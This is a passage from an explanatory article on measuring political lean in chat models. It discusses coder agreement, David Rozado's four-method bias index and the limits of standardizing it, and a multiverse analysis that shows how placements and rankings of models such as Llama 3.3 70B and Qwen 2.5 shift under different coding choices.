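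Coding can be less reliable on some issues than on others. Two annotators in the study coded the stance of 200 training documents on each issue, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.89 for environmental protection to 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. If agreement between coders of model answers varied as much by issue, each bar in a profile would need its own margin of error.

### One score from four methods

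David Rozado instead merged four measurements into one in the 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. The first counts two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "tax increases". For the second, GPT-4o mini labels the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right. The third measures how positively the models write about 290 left-wing and right-wing public figures. The fourth averages the results of three political questionnaires, including the PCT.

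All four methods put the chat models left of centre on average. Agreement across such different tasks is better evidence of a general lean than any one questionnaire could provide. But the methods are not fully independent, because the first two analyse many of the same texts and GPT-4o mini did the coding for both the second and the third.

To combine the results, Rozado standardizes each of them and takes the mean:

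standardized score = (model's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

Standardizing the scores puts word counts and questionnaire results on the same scale, but it also replaces each method's zero with the average of the models. The index can therefore rank the models but cannot show which side of the political centre they are on. Standardizing also gives a method on which the models barely differ as much influence as one on which they differ widely.

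In Rozado's ranking of 20 chat models, an early version of Grok was second least biased, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last. In the *Post*'s test 17 months later, a newer Gemini gave the most balanced answers. Google may have changed the model's behaviour, or the *Post*'s scheme may give credit for a habit that Rozado's methods don't detect. The two rankings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

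The questionnaires placed base models near the centre, while the other three methods showed a very mild lean to the left. Rozado suspects that the base models' often incoherent answers made the questionnaires unreliable. He also says that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking. Publishing the four scores next to the index lets readers see whether a model's rank comes from all four or from one extreme result.

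Rozado tested the phrase counts on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and they correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. This supports using the method to order texts from left to right, but gives less support for treating a score of zero as politically neutral. RightwingGPT, a model that Rozado had trained on right-wing material, used only slightly more Republican than Democratic phrases, possibly because Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English. That would shift every model to the left on this measure.

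### Recomputing a placement under every defensible choice

A more transparent remedy is to vary the choices and report how this affects the placement. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis, and for a political map it takes five steps.

1. Before looking at any results, list the choices of items, codes, weights and refusal rules that a competent researcher could defend, with the reason for each.
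2. Remove combinations that make no sense, such as a refusal rule for a format that doesn't allow refusals.
3. Compute the placement of every model under every remaining combination.
4. Report how often each model stays in its quadrant and how often each pair of models keeps its order.
5. Identify the choices that cause the changes.

Three sets of items, two codebooks, two weightings, three values for a mild answer and three rules for handling refusals make 108 combinations. The models need to answer each set of items, and those answers need to be coded with each codebook, which gives six coded datasets. All 108 placements can be calculated from these six by changing the weighting, the value of a mild answer and the refusal rule.

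The published topic scores from POBs are enough for a small demonstration. Suppose individualism and socialism always belong on the collective–individual axis. Cooperation can be included or left out, because a libertarian can favour it too. So can free speech, because it hardly correlates with the other topics once Mistral Large is excluded. Environmentalism can stay on the progressive–traditional axis or move to this one, since it limits individual choice for everyone's benefit. Refusals can be dropped or scored as zero. These four choices give 16 combinations.

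Nine of the ten models stay progressive and collective in all 16. Qwen 2.5 does so in 12 and is at zero or slightly on the individual side in the other four. The table shows some of the positions with refusals dropped. Positive numbers mean a collective position.

| Topics on the axis | Average of ten models | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
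| Without cooperation | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
| Without free speech | +0.22 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| With environmentalism | +0.26 | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| With environmentalism, without free speech | +0.33 | +0.41 | +0.24 |

We can be fairly confident which side of the axis the models fall on, but not how far they are from zero. The average lean is about five times as large in the last row as in the second, although the models' answers are identical. Changing the refusal rule shifts the ten-model average by less than 0.02, but it shifts GPT-4 Turbo, which refuses often, by up to 0.10.

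The ranking is partly stable. Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 3 always take the first three places, in varying order, and Granite 3.2 is always fourth. Of the 45 pairs of models, 32 keep the same order in all 16 combinations. Most swaps occur lower in the ranking, where the scores are close together.

A count such as 12 out of 16 does not mean there is a 75% chance that Qwen is collective, because the combinations are not a random sample of possible studies, and a researcher can raise the percentage by adding near-duplicates of a favourable choice. Researchers should therefore report the full range of positions next to the count. All 16 combinations also use the same questions, so a slant in the wording would affect every one of them. A second questionnaire would be a harder test, and the pairs that swapped places between the PCT and the survey items suggest that it would change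 the ranking more than the direction of the lean.
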